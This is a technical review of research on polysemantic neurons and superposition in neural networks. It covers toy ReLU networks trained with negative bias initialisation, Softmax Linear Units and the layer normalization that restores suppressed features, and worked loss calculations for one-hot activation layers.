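Jermyn and colleagues used a network with a ReLU on its hidden layer and data in which features occur together. Each of their 512 artificial features is active with probability 1/64 and is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of features f into d = 64 numbers. The trained network receives x = Pf and computes

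y = L₂ ReLU(L₁x + b)

where L₁ and L₂ are matrices and b is a list of offsets, one per neuron. The compression happens before the trained part, so the number of neurons can change without making the input more or less crowded. It was usually 1,024, or two per feature. They trained networks on three tasks:

- The *feature decoder* has to recover the original list f from Pf.
- The *re-projector* has to predict Qf, where Q is another fixed random matrix that compresses the features into 64 numbers.
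- The *absolute value calculator* receives P(f₁ − f₂), for two lists of features, and has to output the absolute difference for every feature. These networks had 2,048 neurons.

On the decoder task, networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached nearly the same loss but had very different neurons. Low learning rates produced many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most of the features. High learning rates produced mostly monosemantic neurons. The network trained at the highest learning rate had one monosemantic neuron for each of 503 features and two for each of another five. The remaining four features had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold, with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

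The networks with low learning rates did not need their mixed neurons, because they had two neurons per feature and equally good monosemantic solutions existed. They also had no L1 penalty, and their neurons couldn't use negative activations to keep two features apart, so unnecessary mixing is not limited to Lecomte and colleagues' setup. A typical mixed neuron in these networks responded to hundreds of features, compared with two in that setup. Jermyn and colleagues tried several techniques but could not work out how these highly polysemantic networks compute their answers.

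They weakly believe that the clean and mixed solutions lie in separate basins, so training can't move from one to the other without passing through a higher loss. If a path of equal loss connected the two solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off. They saw little drift when all features were equally frequent. When some features were much rarer, the number did keep rising, probably because the network was still learning rare features that hardly affect the loss.

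The absolute value task gave stronger evidence that networks don't need mixed neurons, because the solutions with fewer polysemantic neurons had a lower loss.

### Starting with silent neurons

In the decoder networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative offsets and polysemantic ones had positive offsets. A negative offset makes a neuron ignore weak inputs, which are often interference. Suppose eight features are active in 64 dimensions and all feature directions have length 1. If a neuron reads one feature with a simple dot product, the others typically add an error of about 0.2. A neuron that fires only above some threshold avoids most of these false readings.

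Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting the offsets at about −1. The typical input to a neuron at the start was no larger than about √(1/64), or 0.125, so no neuron fired. A ReLU neuron that doesn't fire has no gradient, so ordinary training can't change it. They therefore applied *weight decay*, a steady pull towards zero, to the offsets only. This slowly made the offsets less negative until some neurons began to fire and ordinary gradients could train them. They switched the decay off for the last half of training, so the final network minimized only the original loss.

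With this procedure, decoder networks became highly monosemantic even at very low learning rates, and their loss was about the same as without it. The starting offset mattered little as long as it was below roughly −√p, where p is the probability that a feature is active. In that range, 30 to 50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. With offsets closer to zero, the number fell quickly. The method also worked when feature frequencies followed a power law, and it gave the re-projector roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

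An L1 penalty on the activations could work nearly as well as starting with negative offsets. The best network trained with the penalty was about as monosemantic, and its loss was similar or slightly higher. A stronger penalty leaves fewer neurons mixed but harms performance on the task. With negative offsets, slower decay leaves fewer neurons mixed but makes training take longer. One can also combine the two methods, because the penalty changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, while the offsets change only where training starts.

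An L1 penalty favors activity in few neurons, which reduces mixing in Jermyn and colleagues' network but helps cause it in Lecomte and colleagues'. The likely reason is that features can share a neuron without causing errors in the latter, where they never occur together and opposite signs keep them apart. Neither is true in Jermyn and colleagues' network, so two features on one neuron would often cause errors.

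The procedure was fragile on the harder absolute value task. Several networks remained largely polysemantic despite an initial offset of −1, and getting monosemantic ones also required a high learning rate or slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think that with fast decay the offsets leave the useful negative range before the network has learned the task. The procedure also worked with GELU neurons, but only when the offset started very close to −1 and the initial weights were small. In preliminary experiments, the researchers pulled the offsets towards a negative value throughout training, which should make the result depend less on timing. This produced more monosemantic networks than starting the offsets at zero did, but the researchers had not settled how strong the pull should be.

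### The neurons that stay mixed

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, which were the ones with positive offsets. With 64 input dimensions and negative starting offsets, every decoder network had exactly 65 of these neurons, whatever its learning rate.

By coincidence, Lecomte and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same number, 512²/(4 × 1,024) = 64. But these neurons are not left over from random collisions, because their number depends on the input dimension, which does not appear in that formula. Jermyn and colleagues found 33 such neurons with 32 input dimensions and 130 with 128.

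They make up for what the monosemantic neurons don't do. In the network that Jermyn and colleagues examined most closely, a monosemantic neuron outputs nothing until its feature reaches a strength of about 0.4. Above that, its output rises quickly but stays slightly below the feature's apparent strength, because the feature may not be present. When each feature was active in only one of every 256 inputs, there was less interference, and the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

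Some features have two monosemantic neurons with different functions. A single ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once, and that bend sets the cutoff below which the network ignores signals. A second neuron lets the line bend again at a strength of about 0.8. The network's estimate then rises steeply for uncertain signals between the two bends and stays close to the true value for strong ones.

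Real features can be weak too, so the best guess for a signal below the cutoff is a small positive number, which is slightly better than exactly zero. The polysemantic neurons supply it by adding to each output an amount that grows almost linearly with the feature's strength, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16. Every feature needs nearly the same correction, so separate neurons have no reason to handle it.

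Together, these neurons work almost like a linear map that copies the input features to the output. A perfect copy would be a 512 × 512 identity matrix, but all information passes through the 64 input numbers, so the map can have a rank of at most 64. Jermyn and colleagues calculated the map and found that its singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on each independent direction, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. A map that copies 64 of 512 dimensions returns on average 64/512 = 0.125 of each feature, which fits the measured slopes. The positive offsets keep the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear, and the offsets' effects on the output nearly cancel out.

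This explains why the group has about d neurons, since adding more could not raise the rank of the copy. Jermyn and colleagues do not know why the number is always slightly larger than d. Some neurons also had small offsets and small weights and contributed little to the output, and their purpose remained unclear.

A mostly clean layer can still contain mixed features because the leftover neurons pass on part of the mixture in the input without separating it. These neurons are polysemantic, but researchers can accurately describe them together as one linear map. A direct linear connection from input to output could probably replace them, which would make the layer cleaner and move the mixing into the connection.

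### Too few neurons or too many active features

The case for clean neurons weakens when there are fewer neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks that started with negative offsets with networks that started around zero, at different widths:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with negative starting offsets, compared with offsets around zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
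| 256, 384 and 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Negative starting offsets increased the number of monosemantic neurons, and many neurons became monosemantic even in networks with fewer neurons than features. In the smallest networks, this didn't visibly increase the loss. But 128 neurons are too few for each of 512 features to have its own, so equal loss at that size doesn't mean that the network represented every feature cleanly. At intermediate widths, mixing features within neurons appears to help slightly.

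Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons. Their own results show that this can't be the whole explanation, because networks with 1,024 neurons and low learning rates were also highly polysemantic. A shortage of neurons can make mixing useful, but training can also produce mixing that serves no purpose. It is unclear whether a language model's MLP layers have more neurons than features.

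Monosemantic neurons also disappear when too many features are active at once. Monosemanticity was highest when about 16 of the 512 features were active on an average input, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. It fell steadily beyond that, and with about 128 active features almost no monosemantic neurons remained. This decline was gradual, unlike the abrupt switches in the phase diagrams of two-feature networks. The theory of *compressed sensing*, which deals with recovering sparse lists from few measurements, suggests a reason. Recovering N features exactly, when each is active with probability p, requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to Np log(1/p). 64 dimensions can be enough for eight active features, but when 64 or more features are active, the network can only approximate them, and a different method of computing them may work better.

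Very rare features left more neurons mixed because they appeared so seldom that the offsets had mostly decayed before the network learned them. Slower decay and longer training reduced this effect, so the limit here comes from the training procedure, not from a lack of room in the input.

Wider layers gave more monosemantic neurons, but each extra neuron adds computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by removing connections at random before training and keeping the remaining pattern fixed. Removing even a modest share of connections raised the loss so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same amount of computation. The experiment provides little evidence about methods that select which connections to keep during training.

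## Did softmax linear units remove mixed features or hide them?

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues had already tried to prevent mixed neurons in full language models, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, in *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022). They replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its output. More neurons then looked interpretable, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But there were signs that many mixed features had survived as small activations, which a later step in the network made large again.

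### Neurons that compete

Many transformers use the activation function GELU, which is close to

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so no neuron affects another. The *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

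Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and the function multiplies each input by its softmax value. These values add to 1, and the exponential gives most of that total to the neurons with the largest inputs. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

SoLU also shrinks activity spread over many neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the length, and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps 25%. A feature therefore has more influence on later layers if training places it on a single neuron. Superposition in a layer relies on spreading features over several neurons, so SoLU should make it less useful.

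The suppression is much stronger in a wide layer. Suppose one neuron out of 3,072 has a positive input and the others have an input of zero. An input of 4 gives an output of only 0.07, because the other 3,071 neurons account for nearly all of the softmax total. An input of 8 gives 3.9, and 12 gives 11.8. A neuron's input has to be well above the others before SoLU passes most of it through. In their largest models, Elhage and colleagues calculated the softmax separately for groups of neurons, because no single processor held the whole layer. In informal experiments, this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

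### What it cost

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance.

Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding a layer normalization directly after the activation function, so the layer computes LN(SoLU(x)). They trained models of this kind with between 10 million and 50 billion parameters and compared each with a GELU model of the same size. A GELU model would need to be between 0.95 and 1.05 times the size of each SoLU model to reach the same loss, and 1.01 times the size at 50 billion parameters. In most cases the losses differed by at most 0.01 nats, out of a total between 1.6 and 3. Neither kind of model did better overall on seven tests of language understanding, knowledge and arithmetic, though the SoLU models seemed better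 at arithmetic and the GELU models at TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

Elhage and colleagues wanted their models to perform as well as ordinary ones because they hoped companies would use the method to train large models. Companies spend millions of dollars training a large model and would be reluctant to spend millions more to get the same performance in an interpretable form.

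The comparison may still understate how much SoLU hurts performance, because the GELU models lacked the extra layer normalization. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) had found in *NormFormer* that GELU models benefit from it too. Their 125-million-parameter model, which had several added operations including a layer normalization in the same position, reached a perplexity of 15.88 (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Without that one normalization, the perplexity was 16.14. The difference is about 0.016 nats, which by Elhage and colleagues' conversion is equivalent to a difference of roughly 8% in model size. This figure is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different data and models, but it suggests that a GELU model with the same normalization might have done slightly better than the SoLU model.

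### What the evaluators found

In the blinded test, evaluators had at most two minutes to find a single theme in a neuron's strongest activations. The table gives the share of neurons in which they found one, out of 60 per model.

| Model | Neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| GELU, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
| SoLU with layer normalization, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| GELU, 64 layers | 33% |
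| SoLU with layer normalization, 64 layers | 42% |

The gain of about 25 percentage points appeared at all four smaller sizes, so the choice of neurons is unlikely to explain it. At 64 layers, the difference was only about 8 points, or about 25 neurons out of 60 instead of 20. The standard error of a difference between two samples of 60 is about 9 points, so the largest model may have improved modestly or not at all.

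Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. Neurons in large models may still be monosemantic but represent concepts too sophisticated for evaluators to recognize in two minutes. The researchers had the impression that the concepts in the 64-layer model were more sophisticated. The other possibility is that SoLU works less well in very deep models. If sophisticated concepts were the reason, however, one might expect ordinary neurons to become harder to recognize too, and the share of them that evaluators could recognize hardly changed.

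SoLU also doesn't account for the whole gain in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues trained one 16-layer model with the extra layer normalization but without SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the shares in the other two models. SoLU itself therefore accounts for perhaps 12 of the 25 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on 60 neurons from a single model.

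The researchers also explored the SoLU models freely and found many neurons of kinds they had been unable to find before. In the first MLP layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models, some neurons assemble words from tokens. One neuron responds to the word "die" in German, another to "die" in Dutch, and a third to "die" in Afrikaans. A neuron in the middle layers responds to numbers only when they count people. In the last layers, one neuron fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers".

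The best-supported interpretation in "Softmax Linear Units" is of a neuron in a one-layer model that appears to fire only on base64 text. In a one-layer model, a neuron affects the predictions directly, so the researchers could read its effect from the weights. It raises the probability of random-looking strings of upper- and lower-case letters and lowers that of common English words. The neuron's effect on the output therefore supports the same interpretation as the texts that activate it. For most of the other neurons, the researchers had only looked briefly at examples and were not confident in individual interpretations.

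### How layer normalization brings small activations back

The evaluators judged activations taken from before the extra layer normalization, but the next layer receives them after it. Layer normalization divides each vector by its standard deviation, so a vector that SoLU has made small becomes large again.

A layer with four neurons is enough to see the effect. Leaving out the trained scale and offset that layer normalization usually includes, the calculation gives:

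| Inputs to the neurons | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.9, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | 4.9 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

The first row represents a feature with its own neuron, and the second a feature spread over all four neurons. After SoLU, the first vector is six times as long as the second. After layer normalization, both have length 2, and the spread feature is back to exactly its original values. Someone looking only at the SoLU outputs would see one strong, clean feature and some faint activity that seems negligible, but the next layer receives both at equal strength.

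The third row is the sum of the first two inputs, so it contains both features. The spread feature has almost disappeared, and its effect on the third neuron is now 0.01 after layer normalization. This matches Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. This is useful only if the two kinds rarely need to be active together, much as superposition works best when features are sparse.

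Some spread patterns are lost, because the layer can transmit a pattern only through differences between neurons. If all four inputs are 1, for example, the outputs are equal, and subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

The effect also follows from an identity. Every neuron's output contains the same softmax denominator, and layer normalization cancels any positive factor that all neurons share, so

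LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The competition that motivated SoLU therefore has no effect on the model's predictions once the normalization is in place. A network whose neurons each compute x · exp(x) separately would predict the same text, because dividing by the softmax denominator changes only the activations that researchers see before the normalization. The neurons still influence each other through the normalization, and large inputs keep an advantage, since doubling an input from 2 to 4 multiplies x · exp(x) by about 15.

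Layer normalization can change activations a lot. The inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, −1, 1, −1) after layer normalization. Before normalization, the first neuron's activation is 1.9 for the first input and 0.44 for the second. A search for that neuron's strongest examples would rank a text that produced the first input above one that produced the second, even though the next layer receives the same values for both.

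### The "left" and "right" neuron

The arithmetic shows that a SoLU network can pass mixed features through small activations. To find out whether trained models do this, Elhage and colleagues collected examples across the full range of activations, before and after layer normalization. For many neurons that seemed interpretable, more examples were unrelated to the neuron's apparent feature after normalization than before, especially among weak activations.

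One author then made a more careful count for a single neuron, which responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among examples with weak activations, unrelated ones were much more common after layer normalization than before it.

This evidence is limited because it covers only one neuron, and the author who sorted the examples knew which came from before the normalization and which from after. Elhage and colleagues call the experiment informal and say it may be biased, though they considered the effect too striking to be an artifact. They also give no matching count for an ordinary model. GELU neurons may have just as many unrelated weak activations, so the result can't show that SoLU moved features into them.

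A count of examples doesn't measure how much the network relies on small activations. Elhage and colleagues suspected that many of the hidden features were essential to the model's low loss. Setting the small activations to zero just before the layer normalization would test this directly. A sharp rise in loss would show that the network was using them.

If their interpretation is right, SoLU hid the mixing in the same neurons, at activations too low for the evaluators to notice, and it became visible again one step later. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, a separate group of neurons carried the leftover mixture.

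### Superposition or easier training?

Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the layer normalization made superposition possible again. Elhage and colleagues describe this as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring the superposition hypothesis to other explanations of why neurons are polysemantic.

The improvement may instead have come from layer normalization making the network easier to train. The researchers originally added it for that reason, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations. They later concluded only that smuggled superposition explained at least part of the improvement.

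The GELU experiments by Shleifer and colleagues show that the added normalizations could plausibly benefit training in themselves, since a GELU layer has no softmax suppression to undo. The researchers attribute the benefit to gradients, which determine how much training changes each weight. In most transformers of the time, gradients were much larger in early layers than in late ones, and the added normalizations brought them closer together.

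Adding layer normalization raised the effective size of the GELU model by roughly 8%, which is too little to explain the recovery with SoLU. Without layer normalization, the SoLU model performed like a model 30 to 50% smaller, so returning it to full-size performance meant raising its effective size by 43 to 100%. Layer normalization must have repaired something that SoLU had damaged.

However, layer normalization may have fixed problems unrelated to superposition. In a wide layer, SoLU can turn an input of 4 into 0.07 and an input of 12 into 11.8, so the size of the output can vary enormously from one token to the next. Later layers would have trouble with this even if every feature had its own neuron. SoLU also shrinks monosemantic features that occur together. If ten monosemantic neurons have the same large input, each can keep at most a tenth of it. A sentence may be in French, about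 cooking, and part of a list, so even a network without superposition would lose information. Layer normalization makes up for part of this loss by enlarging the whole vector.

Features can also be spread across neurons without being superposed, if they are rotated away from the neuron axes but don't overlap. SoLU weakens any feature that isn't aligned with a neuron, including these. If training had trouble aligning them, the layer would perform worse with SoLU and recover with normalization, as Elhage and colleagues observed. That result alone therefore doesn't show that the features were superposed.

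The result is therefore evidence that language models use activity spread over several neurons and that suppressing it hurts performance. It is weaker evidence that they do so because they have more features than neurons. Replacing the layer normalization with a fixed scale for each neuron, the same for every token, could help separate the explanations. A fixed scale could correct the average size of the activations but could not enlarge the vectors of particular tokens. If performance still recovered, neither smuggling nor changes of scale between tokens would be needed to explain the recovery.

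### Could clean-looking neurons mislead?

One early reader of the paper found the hidden features extremely concerning for safety, because a model that only appears interpretable could be more dangerous than one that nobody claims to understand. The same concern applies to how researchers choose methods, since they favor those that give clear results and reduce performance only slightly. If mixed features are useful to a network, researchers may end up choosing methods that leave these features in place and fail to detect them.

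Others suspected that SoLU hid features because SoLU models performed as well as ordinary models of the same size. They argued that if networks perform better by representing more features than they have neurons, a model that gave each neuron a single meaning would perform worse. This argument assumes that the superposition hypothesis is true and that neurons are scarce. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, which had two neurons per feature, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions had nearly equal loss. Equal performance is therefore a reason to look for hidden features, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

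Elhage and colleagues themselves warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could easily overlook the remaining features and think they understood every feature. They also thought these remaining features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model. They still considered SoLU a net gain because they understood many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer.

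How convincing this is depends on what one wants from the model. A researcher who wants to discover what kinds of features exist, or to trace one behavior, benefits from every additional clean neuron. The base64 neuron remains informative even if a hundred other features are hidden. A safety inspector who wants to rule out that the model represents something dangerous gets no such benefit, because the dangerous feature could be among those the clean neurons leave out. Examining activations after the layer normalization, at every level of strength, would reduce the risk of overlooking hidden features, but it would also make the neurons look much less clear. The case for a net gain weakened when Anthropic later lost confidence in judging neurons by their strongest activations.

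### Later tests of SoLU models

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined every neuron in a six-layer SoLU model. For each neuron, a program took ten of the texts that activate it most and removed the context that made little difference to the activation. It then replaced the important words with likely alternatives to see which ones also activated the neuron, and used the results to build a graph of word patterns that should make the neuron fire. The researchers then tested the graph on ten other strongly activating texts, counting a neuron as firing if it reached half of its maximum activation.

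The graphs worked well only in the early layers. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that were correct with the share of real firings that were predicted, fell from 0.68 out of 1 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons that respond to more abstract concepts in longer contexts, which ten examples can't cover. A low score is therefore not a sign of polysemanticity. One neuron they found responds to many different words, but only when they are part of a repeated sequence. A list of those words would make the neuron look mixed, even though a single rule describes it.

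Other neurons in the model were clearly mixed. One responds to variations of the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade", and its graph has three unconnected parts. The graphs are built from the strongest examples, so SoLU failed to separate these phrases even at high activation, where it should work best. The study had no GELU model for comparison, so we can't tell whether such neurons were rarer than usual.

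In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons and scored the explanations. They also experimented with activation functions, including a sparse one, and reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores. This supports the general idea that the choice of activation function affects how easy neurons are to explain, but it does not support SoLU in particular.

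SoLU may also cause a network to lose some information altogether. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) by connecting the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map and measuring the combined model's loss. The loss should stay low if the early layers provide everything the later ones need in a form that a linear map can translate.

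Brown and colleagues used small SoLU and GELU models with three and four layers. At every layer they tested, passing SoLU representations to a GELU model raised the loss more than passing GELU representations to a SoLU model. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers, so that GELU representations contain more useful information. If so, SoLU hides some features and also leaves some missing or less accurate.

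The asymmetry may also arise because SoLU models are better at receiving input from elsewhere. When Brown and colleagues joined each model to itself, which should ideally not hurt performance, the SoLU models got worse by less than the GELU models did. Part of the difference between the mixed pairs could have the same cause. The models had at most 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for much larger ones.

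SoLU did not become a standard component, and a 2026 review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. Recent work treats them mainly as a warning. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a function that only reduces activations does not guarantee monosemantic neurons, because it can hide the mixing of features. Barez and colleagues suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network.

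A more limited response is to remove the weak activations that SoLU leaves behind. SoLU makes them small but rarely exactly zero, so layer normalization can still enlarge them. Bricken and colleagues later took activation sparsity to its extreme, which leaves no weak activations that could hide mixed features.

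## Are neurons clean once superposition is impossible?

Bricken and colleagues trained models with *one-hot* activations, in which one neuron is active and the rest are zero. These models can't spread a feature over several neurons, so they have no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

The researchers had thought they could build a model without superposition, but that it would predict text much worse. After spending significant time on the approach, they concluded in October 2023 that it was "more fundamentally non-viable" and turned to sparse autoencoders.

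They published very little about these experiments. They gave no model sizes, training data or scores, and described no individual neurons. They also didn't say how many neurons the layers had, which matters a great deal. The case against training for monosemanticity therefore rests mainly on a small theoretical example.

### One neuron and four features

Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The network has to predict the next token from its only neuron, which is either on or off.

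Language models train to minimize *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it was one half.

If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly when the neuron is on. When it is off, B, C and D are equally likely, so the network gives each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. This happens in three quarters of the texts:

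loss = (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are possible whether it is on or off:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron gives better predictions because it always narrows four possibilities to two, whereas the clean neuron leaves one possibility in a quarter of the texts and three in the rest.

A decoder can often undo superposition or rotation, but it can't undo this mixing, because the network can't tell A from B at all.

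Bricken and colleagues argue that the example applies to very sparse networks in general. They reason that if only one neuron is active at a time, we can consider that neuron and the inputs that activate it, and it may still be better for the neuron to respond to several features. But they leave out how many other neurons the network has.

### Adding neurons to the example

The paper doesn't extend the example to more neurons, but the calculation is short. If a layer has k on/off neurons and at most one fires, the next layer can distinguish k + 1 states, because silence is also a state. With n equally common features, a state shared by g features has a loss of ln g whenever one of them occurs. The average loss is therefore

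Σ (g/n) ln g

where the sum runs over the states. If each neuron is dedicated to one feature, the other n − k features all share the silent state, and the loss is ((n − k)/n) ln(n − k). For eight features, this gives:

| Neurons | Loss with dedicated neurons | Lowest possible loss | Grouping with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.39 | two groups of four |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.69 | four groups of two |
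| 5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | two groups of two, four single features |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | one group of two, six single features |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | eight single features |

Mixing lowers the loss only if dedicated neurons would leave at least three features in the silent state. With six neurons, dedicated neurons are as good as any other arrangement. With seven dedicated neurons, every feature has its own state, and putting two features on one neuron and leaving another unused would raise the loss from 0 to 0.17. The same cross-entropy loss therefore favors mixing in a narrow layer and clean neurons in a wide one. Training could still mix features by accident, as in Lecomte and colleagues' networks, but this would no longer improve the predictions.

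### Common and rare features

The example also depends on the features being equally common. An on/off neuron is most informative if it fires on about half of the texts. Suppose A occurs more often than the other three features, which are equally common. A neuron for A alone then gives a lower loss than a neuron for A and B if A occurs in more than 40% of texts:

| Share of texts with A | Loss, neuron for A alone | Loss, neuron for A and B |
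|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

In a layer with more neurons, each neuron should represent one of the most common features if all the remaining features together are no more common than the rarest feature with its own neuron. For example, if five features have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, two neurons should represent the first two features, one each. The silent state then covers the other three, which together account for the remaining quarter of the texts.

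Language probably has far more rare features than this. In some experiments, Jermyn and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^1.1, motivated by Zipf's law for word frequencies. If 512 mutually exclusive features followed this pattern and a one-hot layer had 256 neurons, the 256 features without a neuron would together be about 170 times as common as the rarest feature with one. Moving some of them onto that feature's neuron would lower the loss. Unequal frequencies can keep the neurons for common features clean, but mixing rare features can still be advantageous.

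### Letting more neurons fire

Allowing several neurons to fire at once can make it more useful to mix features in one neuron. Consider four equally common features, A to D, and two neurons. If at most one neuron may fire, the lowest possible loss is 0.35, which the network can reach by using one neuron for A, the other for B, and neither for C or D. If both may fire together, the network can reduce the loss to zero by using the first neuron for A and C, the second for B and C, and neither for D.

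When features occur together, however, allowing only one active neuron can itself create a shortage of neurons. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 possible combinations. Ten neurons that fire freely can represent the properties separately, but a one-hot layer needs 1,023 neurons to distinguish the same combinations. The polysemantic neurons that Bricken and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their extreme constraint, and a milder limit might produce cleaner neurons at the same width.

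A neuron that responds to one combination can still be monosemantic. In their ordinary one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. They call this a *local code*, whereas a *compositional code* represents the word and the subject separately. A local code can allow sharper predictions, but it requires many more features. With separate features, the model can only add its predictions for what follows "the" to its predictions for what is common in physics, whereas a feature for "the" in physics can favor exactly the nouns that follow it there.

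The example also assumes that an active neuron always has the same strength. If its strength can vary, one neuron is enough for all four features. It could fire at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, C and D. Suppose it adds 10, 20, 30 and 40 times its strength to the scores of the four tokens, which have offsets of −5, −20, −45 and −80. At strength 2, the scores are 15, 20, 15 and 0, so B's token is by far the most likely. The correct token wins by at least 5 points at every strength, and the average loss is about 0.01. This neuron is polysemantic, and the network can recover all four features from one dimension. Limiting a layer to one active neuron therefore rules out superposition only if the neuron's strength carries no information.

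### Unrelated features or one broad feature?

A and B have nothing in common, so a neuron that fires for both is polysemantic by construction. Real features often lead to similar predictions, and merging those features raises the loss less. If A and B both predicted one token and C and D both predicted another, a neuron for A and B would have a loss of zero, while a neuron for A and C would still have a loss of ln 2. A shortage of neurons should therefore make a network merge similar features first.

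Bricken and colleagues' own results suggest that language has many such features. Two of their autoencoder's base64 features, one for letters and one for digits, predict largely the same tokens, although the digit feature gives other digits a lower score. Most people would call a neuron monosemantic if it merged the two. A network has to merge unrelated features only if it has too few neurons even for broad groups of related features, or if some rare features have no close relatives.

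Researchers may also mistake an unfamiliar concept for a mixture. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which increases both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy might think a neuron tracking it was polysemantic. Without examples of the neurons in the one-hot models, outsiders can't tell whether those neurons combined unrelated things, covered broad categories or represented concepts the researchers did not recognize.

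### Why squared error gives a different result

Bricken and colleagues limit their argument to cross-entropy loss. They say that under squared error, clean and mixed neurons may reach the same loss, and clean ones may do better when some features matter more than others.

The four-feature example supports both points. Let the target be 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences between the target and the predicted probabilities. If g equally likely features share a state, the best prediction is 1/g for each of their tokens, and the squared error is 1 − 1/g. A neuron for A alone then gives

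(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/2

and a neuron for A and B gives 1 − 1/2, which is also 1/2.

The difference comes from how the cost of a shared state grows with the number of features in it. The table shows each state's contribution to the average loss, multiplied by the total number of features:

| Features sharing the state | Cross-entropy (g ln g) | Squared error (g − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
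| 2 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.55 | 3 |

Under cross-entropy, each feature added to a state raises the loss by more than the last, so dividing features evenly among the states gives a lower loss than leaving many in the silent state. Under squared error, each added feature raises the loss by the same amount, so if features are equally common, the loss depends only on how many states the network uses, not on how it divides features among them.

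Under squared error, any difference in frequency breaks this tie in favor of a clean neuron. If A occurs in 30% of texts, the loss is 0.47 with a neuron for A alone and 0.50 with a neuron for A and B. Under cross-entropy, the mixed neuron has the lower loss at 30%, and the clean neuron does better only when A occurs in more than 40% of texts.

Squared error does not always prevent mixing, since Elhage and colleagues also used it in the toy models that developed superposition. Clean and mixed neurons give equal loss only when the network can't combine neurons or use how strongly they activate to tell features apart. Bricken and colleagues also use squared error to train their sparse autoencoders, and they argue that a sparsity penalty can therefore discourage superposition in an autoencoder even though sparsity fails to produce clean neurons in a language model.

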